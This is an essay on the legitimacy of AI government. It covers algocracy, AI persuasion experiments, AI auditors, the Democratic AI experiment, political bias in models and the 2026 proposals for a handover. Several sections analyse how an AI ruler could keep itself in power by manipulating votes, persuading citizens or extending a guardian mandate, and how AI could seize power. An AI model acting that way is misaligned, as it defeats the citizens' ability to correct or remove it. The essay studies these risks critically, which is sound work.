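Ten years earlier, John Danaher had argued in *The Threat of Algocracy* that government by systems people can't follow lacks legitimacy even if its results are good. He says public decisions are legitimate only if people can participate in making them and understand how they are made. Growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by limiting both.

Danaher illustrates the threat with an Amazon warehouse. Software puts each item wherever there is free shelf space, so a book may sit next to a saucepan. This is efficient, and the workers know why the company does it, but they can't find anything without the software. Danaher fears that government could come to depend on software in the same way, through a series of changes that people accept because each one improves results.

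He argues that good results aren't enough, because a court that cared only about accuracy could justify treating witnesses cruelly if that produced better evidence. But this doesn't show that citizens must understand the court, since cruelty is wrong for other reasons. His argument for understanding rests on equality. If the state forces you to do something, it should treat you as someone who can examine and challenge its grounds for doing so. So taxpayers need to know something about the factors an algorithm uses to find likely tax evaders, not just that it finds them, though they don't need every detail.

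Danaher doesn't want to abolish algorithmic systems, which he thinks could help understaffed tax offices and might treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do. But he doubts that human review would solve the problem. Some systems are too complex for any reviewer to understand, and ordinary citizens would need experts to explain the rest, which would replace rule by algorithms with rule by those experts.

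One reply is that he exaggerates. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* points out that many public systems use simple models, such as decision trees, and that there are promising ways to explain particular outputs of the complex ones. This is reassuring about a program that calculates housing benefit, but much less so about an AI whose claim to rule rests on understanding things we can't.

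Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only because it violates duties and rights. A minister who won't say why she refused you a visa has failed in a duty she owes you. Algorithms don't seem to have such duties, so Volkov concludes that the usual standards of legitimacy apply to them with less force, and that critics of algocracy need new arguments.

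He is probably right that opacity matters because of its effects on people. If an opaque machine allocated parking spaces and nobody had a claim to any particular one, few people would feel wronged. But that doesn't mean the state escapes its duties by using a machine. Dice have no duties, but a town that decided visa cases by rolling them would still owe the applicants a reason. The objection is most interesting after a full handover, when no human official would have duties to citizens and they would have nobody to demand reasons from. That seems like a good argument against the handover.

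### Authorising what you don't understand

*Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* (Slater, 2025) gives another reason why understanding matters. Slater imagines an AI called Landru that designs better laws than politicians do. At first the politicians just adopt its proposals. Then one of them ignores its advice, things go badly, and angry citizens vote to defer to Landru automatically. Its laws still reflect what people want, but Slater thinks the citizens have lost something because they no longer authorise the decisions that shape their lives.

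He compares this to an employer whose assistant makes important decisions without asking. The employer may feel wronged even if she would have made the same choices. If she had told the assistant to decide everything, she couldn't complain, but the decisions still wouldn't be fully hers. Slater argues that a people governs itself only if it makes enough important decisions over time and bears responsibility for them. People can't be responsible for a choice if they know nothing about its content or the reasons for it. So a single vote to install Landru isn't enough, and the public needs regular votes on policy and an AI that can explain its proposals.

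Slater doesn't require every citizen to follow the explanation, since those who understand it can explain it to the others. Danaher would see this as another form of epistocracy. But democracies already depend on people who explain things to others, and a voter can compare what rival newspapers and parties tell her. This becomes dangerous when everyone who understands the AI works for it or for its developer.

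Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, also worries about experts, and argues that publishing a model's technical details mainly empowers specialists from private companies. Telling people what to change to get a better decision can lead them to follow advice that makes no sense to them. Parents who want their child back from the state, for example, will do almost anything an algorithm recommends. Pamuk proposes that governments instead justify the whole system in terms the public can understand, by explaining how it distributes benefits and burdens and what politically chosen standards it uses to do so.

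Telling citizens what a decision is for and what it risks seems a more realistic aim than explaining every calculation. A patient can consent to an operation without knowing how to perform it, as long as she knows its purpose, risks and alternatives. Voters could similarly authorise an AI to keep inflation near 2%, but not to govern well in general, because that goal tells them almost nothing about what it will do. The justification an AI publishes also may not be the real reason for its decision, and a more capable AI would find it easier to write a convincing one.

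### A vote to remove the AI

If citizens can't follow the AI's reasons, they could perhaps judge it by results and vote every few years on whether to keep it. Voters already judge governments this way. Few understand monetary policy, but they notice when food gets expensive.

This works for problems that show up quickly and have an obvious cause, but it works badly for others. An AI that cut spending on flood defences could lower taxes at once and win several votes before the flood came. If it spent the money and prevented the flood instead, it might lose its first vote, because nobody would see the disaster it had prevented. Elected politicians face the same incentives, but a superintelligent AI would be much better at finding policies that look good on voting day. If it wanted to stay in power, it would choose policies to win the vote.

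Voters could judge an AI government better if a few provinces stayed under human government, because they could compare hospitals, wages and flood damage on each side of the border. The comparison wouldn't be exact, since companies and ambitious people would move to whichever side was doing better, and it would reveal little about defence or foreign policy. Keeping some provinces under human government would also preserve the skills people need to take government back. Rost warns that a formal power to override the AI is of little use if humans lack the practical ability to exercise it. After thirty years without human ministers, citizens might vote to keep a bad AI because they had nobody to replace it with, and some transfers of power might be impossible to reverse.

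### Whether the vote would be free

A vote to remove the AI also has to work when the AI campaigns to stay in power. The best evidence on how persuasive AI is comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI, and then rated it again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

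Random members of the public moved opinion by 4.7 percentage points more than the control chat did. Winners of a persuasion tournament moved it by 7.2 points more, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The AI beat the debaters by another 4.6 points, even though they had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching against the AI narrowed this gap but did not close it. Across the first two experiments, 48% of people who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to charity.

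Effects on votes for candidates may be smaller. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study in which about six minutes with a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris. But *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that experiments in four countries shifted opposition voters by 10 points or more in many cases. If 55% of voters wanted to remove the AI, it could survive by winning over one in ten of them, provided it kept its own supporters.

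To persuade citizens, a governing AI would first have to get them to talk to it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, stress that a message persuades voters only if they receive it as well as accept it. Campaigns struggle to get voters' attention, a problem that experiments avoid by paying people to chat. A governing AI would struggle less, because citizens would have to deal with it whenever they needed a permit or a doctor.

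A voter can be persuaded and still vote freely. Hackenburg and colleagues trace the AI's advantage to how quickly it supplies large amounts of information, and someone who changes her mind because she has learned something true is voting more freely than before. But she can't check most of what the AI tells her in 14 minutes, and the AI would be arguing about its own job. Human incumbents do that too, but their opponents can usually argue about as well as they can.

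Some simple rules would help limit the AI's power to persuade citizens. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a card that told people before a chat that the bot meant to persuade them, and showed them its instructions. The card reduced persuasion on all 60 issues, by an estimated 2 points or more on each. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) finds that a little education also helps. A country could also forbid the AI to campaign, as Britain restricts what civil servants may announce before an election. These rules need an enforcer independent of the AI.

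### Rival AIs as auditors

Citizens could use other AIs to check the one in power and to argue against it before a vote. Rost thinks any workable proposal would probably need several AIs that check each other. The obvious worry is that people who can't judge the ruler can't judge the AIs that check it either. Danaher raises a similar worry about giving every citizen a personal AI assistant, since somebody else would have to design the assistants and people might simply defer to them. He also notes that top players could be a handicap in chess teams that paired a human with a computer, because they overruled the computer too often.

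Still, an auditor can help people who don't fully understand it by narrowing down what they need to check. Suppose a ruling AI makes 10,000 important decisions a year and 100 of them are seriously wrong. An auditor catches 80 of the 100, but also flags 5% of the good decisions, which adds 495 false alarms. Humans then have 575 cases to examine instead of 10,000, and about one in seven is a real mistake. This helps only if they can tell which cases are the real mistakes. An inspector can check a report that a flood barrier was never built. But if the auditor predicts that the ruler's pension plan will fail in forty years and the ruler predicts that it won't, voters must again choose which AI to believe.

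The auditor would also need to be independent. Different developers should build it, and the opposition or the courts should choose it, since an auditor that the ruler trained or selected might share its faults or protect it. It would need access to the same data and comparable computing power, or the ruler could hide things from it and out-argue it in public. A government that met these conditions could hold an AI to account where disputes come down to facts people can check, such as whether a road exists or inflation has stayed low. Rost himself suggests limiting the AI's mandate to areas where people can judge outcomes. This limit would exclude most of the decisions for which meritocrats want an exceptionally able ruler, including long-term planning and foreign policy.

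## Value disagreement: an AI that designs rules people vote for

An auditor can check whether an AI government built a road, but not whether it should have spent the money on pensions instead. Suppose a country has to choose between policies X and Y, and everyone accepts these scores out of ten:

| | Growth | Equality | Liberty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Policy Y | 4 | 8 | 5 |

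Someone who gives growth a weight of 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each should choose X, which wins by 6.6 to 5.0. Someone who gives equality the 0.6 should choose Y, which wins by 6.6 to 4.6. Even a perfect forecaster who knew all six scores couldn't say which policy was better until someone set the weights. Equal weights give an exact tie here, and choosing them is still a value judgment that a point of growth is worth a point of equality.

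One way to set the weights is to let people vote. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained an AI solely to design a rule that people would vote for.

### The Democratic AI experiment

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) used an online investment game with groups of four. In each round, one player received 10 coins, and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10. Everyone chose how many coins to put into a common fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60%, and a referee then divided it among the players. If the referee divides the fund equally, each coin a player contributes returns only 0.4 coins to that player, so players earn more by keeping their coins and taking a share of what others contribute.

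The AI's rule competed with three others, which correspond to familiar views about justice. The strict egalitarian rule gives everyone an equal share. The libertarian rule gives each player back 1.6 times what they put in. The liberal egalitarian rule pays players according to the fraction of their coins they put in, on the grounds that nobody chose how many they started with. Suppose the rich player puts in 4 of her 10 coins, while three poor players with 2 coins each put in everything. The fund grows from 10 coins to 16, and the rules divide it like this:

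| Rule | Rich player gets | Each poor player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Libertarian | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1.9 | 4.7 |

The researchers first built simulated players by training neural networks to imitate how people had played in earlier games. Pilot games had shown that people's votes depended mostly on how much a rule paid them relative to their starting coins, so the simulated players voted on that basis. The researchers then trained the AI to find rules that won as many of these simulated votes as possible. Finally, new human players spent ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted for the one they wanted to play again for money.

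The AI's rule won 66.2% of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian one and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian one. It did no better than the liberal egalitarian rule when the starting coins were most unequal. The researchers also trained 61 former players for about an hour to act as referees and paid them £2 for every vote they won, but 62.4% of the people who played under both preferred the AI.

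Like the liberal egalitarian rule, the winning rule paid people according to the fraction of their coins they put in, but it paid almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half. The rich player in the example, who put in 40%, would have got very little. The human referees were more lenient with rich players who held back, and they rewarded generous poor players less.

Koster and colleagues also trained a second AI on simulated players who cared only about their own winnings and played rationally. When starting coins were unequal, it paid out mainly to the three poor players, who had three of the four votes. When real people played under its rule, the rich players soon stopped contributing, everyone ended up with less, and 57.2% of voters preferred the first AI's rule.

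### What the votes settled

The experiment shows that an AI can find a more popular rule than people can, at least in a small game. It doesn't show that the AI could identify a just rule, because the researchers scored it only on votes. The AI treated the rich player tolerably well because she could stop contributing. If she couldn't have withheld her coins, the AI might have won the most votes by letting the other three players take them all. Real minorities often can't withhold anything that the majority needs. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of majority tyranny and suggest building protections for minorities into the AI's objective. But then someone other than the majority has to decide what those protections are.

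*LLM Economist* (2025) reports a similar result from a simulation in which language models played workers who elected one of themselves to set taxes each year. In a group of three, two workers kept electing each other and left the third about 25% worse off. Language models aren't people, but this is what you would expect from majority rule without protection for the minority.

The researchers also made several political choices before anyone voted. They recruited players in Britain and the United States, gave each one vote, and let a simple majority decide. In a later review, *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) say that training an AI on votes gives only "a limited version of democracy", without deliberation, institutions or representative leaders. They add that people who know their behaviour will train the AI may behave strategically to influence it. Koster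 and colleagues had already said that their results don't support "AI government", and that elected people should decide what to put into practice.

The review also describes an earlier project, the AI Economist, in which researchers chose the goal themselves. An AI set taxes in a simulated economy to maximise productivity multiplied by equality. It taxed every income level at more than 50%, and lower incomes at up to 80%. The government returned the revenue in equal payments, so poor workers may still have gained overall, but it is hard to imagine voters approving the tax schedule. Multiplying productivity by equality is one way to weight them, and nobody in the simulated economy had chosen it.

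A follow-up experiment compared an AI's goal with what people preferred. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) had an AI manage a shared pool of resources. Each round it gave some to four players, who could keep them or put some back, and whatever they put back grew by 40%. The AI's score was the total amount the players took home, which was about 150% more than under the best of the researchers' first rules.

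The researchers then studied what the AI did and wrote a simple rule that copied its main idea, which was to share almost equally when the pool was nearly full and otherwise favour players who gave back. A retrained AI made more money than the simple rule but shared it less equally. The players clearly preferred the simple rule, which they judged fairer and easier to understand. This may be partly because the researchers explained the simple rule to them but told them only that the AI aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. Still, an official who compared the two only on total income would have chosen the one that players liked less.

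Work from 2026 has mostly extended the method, with researchers still choosing the goals. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) finds that learned rules do better than fixed ones in simulations, and extracts simpler versions of the learned rules that people can inspect. *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules* (2026) uses language models to write the rules that turn residents' votes into a list of public projects. These rules do well on total benefit and fairness as the researchers define them, so a city that adopted one would have to decide whether it agreed with those definitions.

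### Whether there are right answers about justice

Perhaps a ruler can be right or wrong about the weights too. Most people now think slaveholders gave far too little weight to the liberty of the people they enslaved, not that they just had different tastes. Slaveholders had false beliefs about those people and a financial interest in keeping those beliefs. If most moral disagreement comes from ignorance, self-interest and bad reasoning, a reasoner without these faults should get closer to the truth. A highly capable AI could then be an expert on justice, much as it could be an expert on pensions.

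It would be very hard to know whether an AI was a moral expert, since accurate forecasts wouldn't show that it was right about the value of equality. If several AIs independently reached the same moral conclusions, that would be some evidence, though not much if they had all learned from the same text. People could also judge the AI's arguments for themselves, which is how philosophers earn trust. But AI is already better than expert debaters at changing people's minds, so its success in persuading us would be weak evidence that it was right. Even a proven moral expert would have to explain why its knowledge entitled it to give orders.

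The opposite view is that some disagreement would remain even among perfect reasoners. Rawls thought that reasonable people disagree partly because they have lived different lives and because the considerations on each side are real but hard to compare. A woman who grew up under secret police and a man who grew up hungry might both reason flawlessly, yet give different weights to liberty and equality. If neither is mistaken, a better reasoner has no mistake to correct, and only a fair procedure can settle what they should do together. Estlund's requirement that political justifications be acceptable to every qualified point of view also points naturally to this conclusion.

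The philosophers Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali apply this idea to language models. According to Inoue's summary in *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, they argue that such models shouldn't replace the fair and transparent procedures people need to reconcile competing interests and values, especially where power is unequal and moral disagreement is deep.

Both views are probably partly right. Giving no weight to a minority's liberty is a mistake, but it is much less clear that there is one correct way to weigh growth against equality. In the opening example, if the weight of liberty stays at 0.2, X wins when growth gets more than about 0.42, and Y wins when it gets less. If moral reasoning could show only that the right weight for growth was between 0.2 and 0.6, both policies would remain reasonable and people would still need to vote. If it could show that growth deserved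 at least 0.5, X would be the right answer, and a vote could only confirm it or get it wrong. So the case for an AI ruler depends on how far good reasoning can narrow the range, which nobody knows.

In *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy*, the Spanish philosopher Daniel Innerarity (2024) argues that AI can't take over democracy, whereas most opponents of AI rule say that it shouldn't. He concludes that both the hopes and the fears of a takeover are exaggerated, because both wrongly assume that better data and more computing power would eventually make it possible. In his view, machines and people make decisions in very different ways, and people have their greatest advantage in the part of politics that is strictly political.

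This argument is risky as a prediction about what AI will be able to do. When Innerarity's article appeared online in February 2023, an AI had already won more votes than people who were paid to win them, although only in a very simple game. The argument is more convincing as a claim about what politics is for. If people have to settle the weights together, an AI can't find the answer in the data, however much computing power it has, because no answer exists until people settle it.

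But even then, democracy might not be safe. A general can seize a country without being good at reconciling its citizens' values, and an AI might do so too. Innerarity's argument is a reason not to give AI power, but it shouldn't make us much less worried that AI will seize it.

### Helping a public find its will

An AI could leave the decision to the public and still help people work out what they want. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, favour this use, although they deny that there is a single collective will for the AI to discover. One of their reasons is an old problem with voting. Suppose seven people rank three options:

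- Four people prefer A to B and B to C.
- Two people prefer B to C and C to A.
- One person prefers C to B and B to A.

If only first choices count, A wins with four votes. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice earns one, B wins by 9 points to 8. Both counting rules are reasonable, so an AI that knew everyone's preferences perfectly would still need someone to choose the rule, just as it needed someone to set the weights on growth and equality.

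Revel and Pénigaud propose a tool called an AI Reflector. It would talk to each person privately, offer facts and opposing arguments, and then summarise where the public agrees and disagrees. They want people to treat the summary as guidance rather than a decision.

One reason they give is that everyone can understand how "one person, one vote" works, while nobody can check how a language model has combined thousands of interviews. Better tools for inspecting AI might eventually solve this problem, but another of their reasons would apply however much the technology improved. If a government could claim to carry out exactly what the people want, its opponents would have no standing to object, since they are supposedly among those people. Elected politicians also claim to speak for the people, but everyone knows this is partly false, which leaves room for an opposition.

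Hidalgo instead proposes giving each citizen a bot that acts for them. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes tests in which language models predicted people's policy choices better than assuming that everyone agrees with their favourite party on everything. That is useful if you want to vote on hundreds of questions, but the prediction matters most where you disagree with people like you, which is probably where it is most likely to be wrong.

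*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of involving people in a decision. The 746 American participants helped to divide a budget among priorities for AI safety. In one version, they joined a discussion with four AI agents that stood in for other people. In another, an AI agent interviewed them and then spoke for them in the discussion. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget by itself. On a ten-point scale, average satisfaction was 7.6 for taking part directly, 6.9 for having a representative and 6.1 for the single AI. Participants also rated the single AI's process as less fair than the other two, whose fairness ratings didn't differ reliably.

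These ratings suggest that people care about having someone argue for them, not only about having their views recorded, but they don't establish who ought to decide. One weakness of the study is that even the direct discussion included no other humans. When participants compared being represented by an agent with talking to other people, they split about evenly.

In almost 6,000 simulated discussions, the same study found that agents had more influence on the final budget if their instructions told them to write at greater length or to cooperate less. Agents based on Claude also had more influence than the rest, and agents based on Mistral had less. This is a serious problem for AI representatives because an assembly of them could favour citizens who had pushier representatives or could afford better ones, whereas ballots count equally. Anthis and colleagues recommend using the agents to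 amplify what people say, not to replace people.

### Who writes the AI's values

An AI that ruled would have to start with some values, and at present the companies that build AI models choose those values. Anthropic developed a method called constitutional AI. The company writes a list of principles, and the model uses them to criticise and revise its own answers. Training then rewards answers that an AI judges to fit the principles well.

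Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, thinks publishing an AI's principles is better than hiding its values, since people can read them and argue about them. But the principles don't explain how the AI reached a given decision, and the public has to trust a private company to make political choices on its behalf. Abiri proposes that citizens write the constitution through public hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations. Developers would then have to train every leading AI model used in the country on it.

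In a small trial of public drafting in 2023, Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for an AI and vote on them. About half of the ideas in the resulting text overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. When Anthropic trained one model on each text, the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias, but the two had similar political leanings. Participants were deciding how a chatbot should behave, so they had much less at stake than if they were writing the values of a government.

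A public constitution would be more legitimate than a company's because the people who have to live under it would have written it. It would still have to be short enough to read, and short principles leave many details unspecified. Suppose citizens agree that growth matters somewhat more than equality, and that liberty should have a weight of 0.2. An AI could give growth 0.41 and equality 0.39, in which case Y wins, or growth 0.45 and equality 0.35, in which case X wins. Both weightings follow the constitution, so the choice would depend on the AI's training, and citizens might never learn that there had been a choice.

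Human judges have similar freedom when they interpret a constitution, but they disagree publicly and retire, and later governments appoint judges with different views. If every part of the government ran on one model, that model's interpretation of "somewhat more" would apply to every decision. Citizens could limit this by voting on a sample of hard cases and requiring the AI to follow the pattern of their answers. They would need to repeat the vote regularly, because people's values change and the next generation may weigh them differently than their parents did.

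The drafters would also have to decide who counts as the public. A majority could write a constitution that gives little weight to a minority's religion or language, as majorities have often done with human constitutions. Abiri's proposal makes the AI answer to a political community, but doesn't by itself ensure that the community is just.

### The values that current models already have

Current AI models give some values more weight than others even when nobody has told them to. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) asked four older models to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve areas. On average the models gave pensions about 15%, while European countries typically spend 40% to 45% of their social budgets on them. GPT-4o gave pensions about $31 billion of Spain's $390 billion, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave them about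 $100 billion. If Spain had let one of these models set its budget, pensioners' incomes would have depended heavily on which model it chose.

The comparison with real budgets is rough because the list included areas such as education and the environment, which the European figures leave out. An even split among twelve areas would give each 8.3%, and GPT-4o gave pensions 7.9%, so its figure may mostly reflect spreading the money evenly rather than a bias against pensioners. That would still be a poor way to govern.

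Tests of political opinion mostly find that models lean left. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39, while xAI's Grok averaged about −8, which wasn't reliably different from zero. A Washington Post investigation of six models also found that they generally lean left, even those marketed as conservative. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the most skewed answers, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of cases.

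How far left the models seem to lean depends a lot on how researchers question them. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight models in 14 languages and found that most were on the libertarian left on average, but the language, instructions and answer format all had a large effect on the scores. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found a left lean in six models on three different tests. When the person asking appeared to be a conservative Republican, the answers moved to the right, most of all in the models that had leaned furthest left. Some of the measured lean may therefore come from the models' inferences about who is asking. This would still be a problem in an AI ruler, because its policies might depend on who was talking to it.

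It is also hard to agree on what counts as balanced. Anthropic tested models for even-handedness by having Claude grade their answers, then had GPT-5 grade a sample as a check. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that the two graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them hadn't really done what the user asked.

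A left lean doesn't prove that a model is wrong. If there are right answers about justice, they may be to the left or right of the average voter's views, and a bias test can't show which. If there aren't, a lean in either direction is a problem in a ruler, because it gives some citizens' values extra weight that nobody agreed to. Balance doesn't solve this, because although Gemini can present both sides and let a voter decide, an AI that governed would have to choose between them.

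The leanings are also easy to change. Harrison (2025) describes experiments by Hall and two co-authors in which a small change to the instructions made many models' answers more neutral, and users trusted those answers more. But in an AI government, a similarly small change could move money from pensions to housing without a vote in parliament.

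## The 2026 proposals to hand government to AI

No country has yet let an AI govern it, but some people openly argue that humanity should eventually give AI permanent control. In October 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published *Against Against Handover*, a widely discussed defence of the idea. He treats the state as a service provider whose work machines may take over once they do it better.

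According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Alexander distinguishes two views that critics tend to confuse. Successionists want AI to replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even at humanity's expense. Handoverists put human interests first, but think that putting aligned AIs in control may serve those interests best. Almost everyone in AI safety rejects successionism, but Alexander finds handoverism plausible.

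Many people close to the technology seem to agree with him, though some are more resigned than enthusiastic. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo describes an employee of a leading AI company who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule everyone. He didn't prefer this but saw no other option once superintelligence exists, and he was more afraid that everyone would die. Teslo estimates that 30–40% of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of this view, and that it is more common among people in core roles at the companies. This is her impression after only three weeks of living in San Francisco, not a survey result.

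Alexander's comparison with a service provider is convincing for much of what states do. Few people care whether a clerk or a program renews their passport, as long as it arrives. But a state also decides which services to provide and forces people to pay for them. Customers can also leave a provider they dislike, so the comparison supports hiring an AI on terms that citizens can cancel, but not handing government to it permanently.

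### Five arrangements

Alexander describes five arrangements, from limited guardianship to a godlike AI. Their names, which Parekh lists, suggest what kind of government each would be:

1. Kemalist AI. Kemalism is the founding ideology of the Turkish republic, and Turkey's army long saw itself as its guardian. The army overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980, and let elections resume within a few years both times. An AI guardian of this kind would leave ordinary politics to people and step in only when they threatened the constitution.
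2. President Claude. An AI, here named after Anthropic's model, would hold the office of a human president.
3. Parliament of Angels. A number of benevolent AIs would decide together. James Madison wrote in 1788 that if angels governed people, government would need no controls.
4. Night Watchman. Philosophers use this name for a state that protects people from force, theft and fraud and does nothing else. An AI night watchman would keep the peace and leave the rest to people.
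5. God. A godlike AI would choose its own direction for itself and for humanity.

As Teslo reads him, Alexander seems to favour the fifth, provided people are first satisfied that the AI is fully aligned. He would then simply prompt it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

Even the more limited arrangements may require giving an AI enormous power. To stop anyone starting a war or building a biological weapon, a Night Watchman would have to inspect every laboratory and be able to defeat every army. An AI that could do this could also take over the rest of government. A guardian that judges for itself when the constitution is in danger can also decide how far its own powers extend. Turkey's military, acting as such a guardian, overthrew the prime minister in 1960 and later hanged him.

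Teslo considers *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent members of the AI safety community, the most concrete account of handover. It recommends a course for the world to take, so it relies on governments making good decisions. A real handover might happen in much worse conditions. For example, a government that believed a rival was three months from its own handover would be strongly tempted to skip the last round of safety tests.

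### Merit, fear and competition

The clearest argument from merit comes from an essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation. The essay argues that we should hand control to philosophically reflective AIs because they are more likely to answer important moral questions correctly and less likely to make horrendous moral errors. This is the old case for rule by the wise, with moral insight in place of political expertise. It has the same weakness, because having correct moral views doesn't by itself give anyone the right to rule.

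The essay also responds to the worry that a handover would disenfranchise humans. It argues that without a handover, far more beings may lack political standing, because there could be vast numbers of digital minds with interests of their own. One of its proposals is to give AIs basic political rights.

This second argument isn't meritocratic. Citizens get a vote because the laws apply to them, not because they are wise, and a digital mind with interests could claim a vote for the same reason. But AIs are easy to copy, and in a country with 50 million human voters, 60 million copies of one AI would be a majority. One of Forethought's readers objects that powerful people would therefore create digital minds as fast as they could and have them vote in their makers' interests.

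Other arguments for handover depend more on how bad the alternatives are than on how good the AI is. *The Enlightened Absolutists* distinguishes three possible dictators in a world with extremely powerful AI: the head of the company that controls it, a government that uses it to suppress opposition, and the AI itself. Someone who fears the first two enough may prefer an AI with good values, even if it would govern no better than an ordinary democracy.

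In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Most of the risk involves a head of government, and routes involving only a company leader total about 8%. These figures are partly gut estimates, but they help show how fear affects the argument.

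In a made-up example, the future is worth 100 if a well-aligned AI rules, 80 if people govern themselves tolerably well, 20 if a tiny group rules, and 0 if a misaligned AI rules. If people could count on governing themselves tolerably well, handing power to an AI would be worthwhile only if the risk of misalignment was below 20%. If there is instead a 23% chance that a tiny group will rule, the human alternative is worth only about 66, and a handover is worthwhile at a risk of up to about 34%. People would accept the greater risk because their other options are worse, even though the AI is no wiser or more virtuous.

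The gamble can succeed only if the handover takes control away from the tiny group. If its members could secretly shape the AI's values before it took power, they would rule through it, and neither elections nor their own deaths would end their rule.

Competition gives people a different reason to hand over control. Suppose two hostile countries have similar air forces, but one requires an officer to approve every interception while the other lets its AI fire within a second. The first country will probably drop its requirement, although both would be safer if both required approval. Companies face similar pressure. In *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an OpenAI employee who posts as roon grants that handover is easy to oppose in principle, but says organisations keep giving more of themselves to AI because doing so has brought success.

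Competition might explain how an AI came to rule, but it wouldn't give the AI a right to rule. An AI that governs because countries with human governments lost to countries without them has much the same claim to power as a conqueror. The two countries could also solve their problem with a treaty that kept officers in charge on both sides, if each could check that the other was obeying it.

The five arrangements need different justifications. The Kemalist AI and the Night Watchman need only be more trustworthy than the people they restrain, and they don't have to know how much equality is worth compared with growth. President Claude and the Parliament of Angels need a fuller argument from merit because they would govern from day to day. God needs the fullest argument because it would choose humanity's goals as well as the means of reaching them.

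### What proof of alignment would have to show

Alexander's preferred arrangement requires people to have first determined "to our own satisfaction" that the AI is fully aligned. Teslo doubts we could ever determine this. We certainly can't with current methods, since METR's reviewers couldn't confidently rule out misalignment even in Anthropic's 2026 models.

It also matters whose satisfaction counts. An AI's developers know the most about it, but they have a great deal to gain from approving it. The public knows the least about it and has the most to lose. If a company's staff are satisfied and everyone else is worried, the condition is met only for the staff.

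Alignment can also mean two things here. For nonplus, an aligned AI does what the people controlling it intend. Alignment in this sense makes rule by a tiny group easier, because the group's machines will never disobey. The godlike AI needs alignment in a second sense, which means having good values of its own and acting on them even when its makers want something different. If a perfectly obedient AI were told to arrange the world as it saw fit, it would try to work out what the person who typed the prompt had in mind, so that person would be the ruler.

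Obedience is easier to test than good values, because examiners can give an order and see whether the AI carries it out. To test for good values, they would need to agree on what the AI should do when its makers are wrong. They might agree that it should refuse to help with a massacre, but they would disagree about abortion, borders or the rights of animals, and a godlike AI would have to settle all of these.

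Jack Despain Zhou argues in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026) that perfect alignment is impossible. He says no complex mind is perfectly aligned even within itself, because each person, group or AI is a coalition of competing wills. In his view, humanity has no single will that an AI could carry out, so any permanent settlement would have permanent losers, who would be right to reject it.

If Zhou is right, the AI can never be fully aligned, so Alexander's condition for a handover can never be met. Alexander could instead require only that the AI be aligned well enough. That standard is reasonable for a president, since no president has ever been perfectly aligned with the public, but it is much less reasonable for a ruler nobody can remove. A president with a slightly wrong view of what people need may do little harm in four years, but a godlike AI might build a whole civilisation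 around that view.

### Lending power and giving it away

In a revocable delegation, a government hands over a power but can take it back. In 1997 the British government let the Bank of England set interest rates. Parliament can at any time repeal the law that gave the Bank this power. If an AI did the same job under the same law, it would make binding decisions, but its power would still depend on a human parliament.

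Denmark once made a transfer of power that was meant to be permanent. In 1660 an assembly of nobles, clergy and townsmen made the monarchy hereditary and left the king to settle the constitution. He made himself absolute ruler, and his successors kept that power until 1848, when a crowd marched on the palace and the king agreed to give it up. The Danes got their power back because their kings still needed Danish soldiers, officials and taxpayers, whereas a godlike AI with its own factories and weapons wouldn't need anyone's cooperation.

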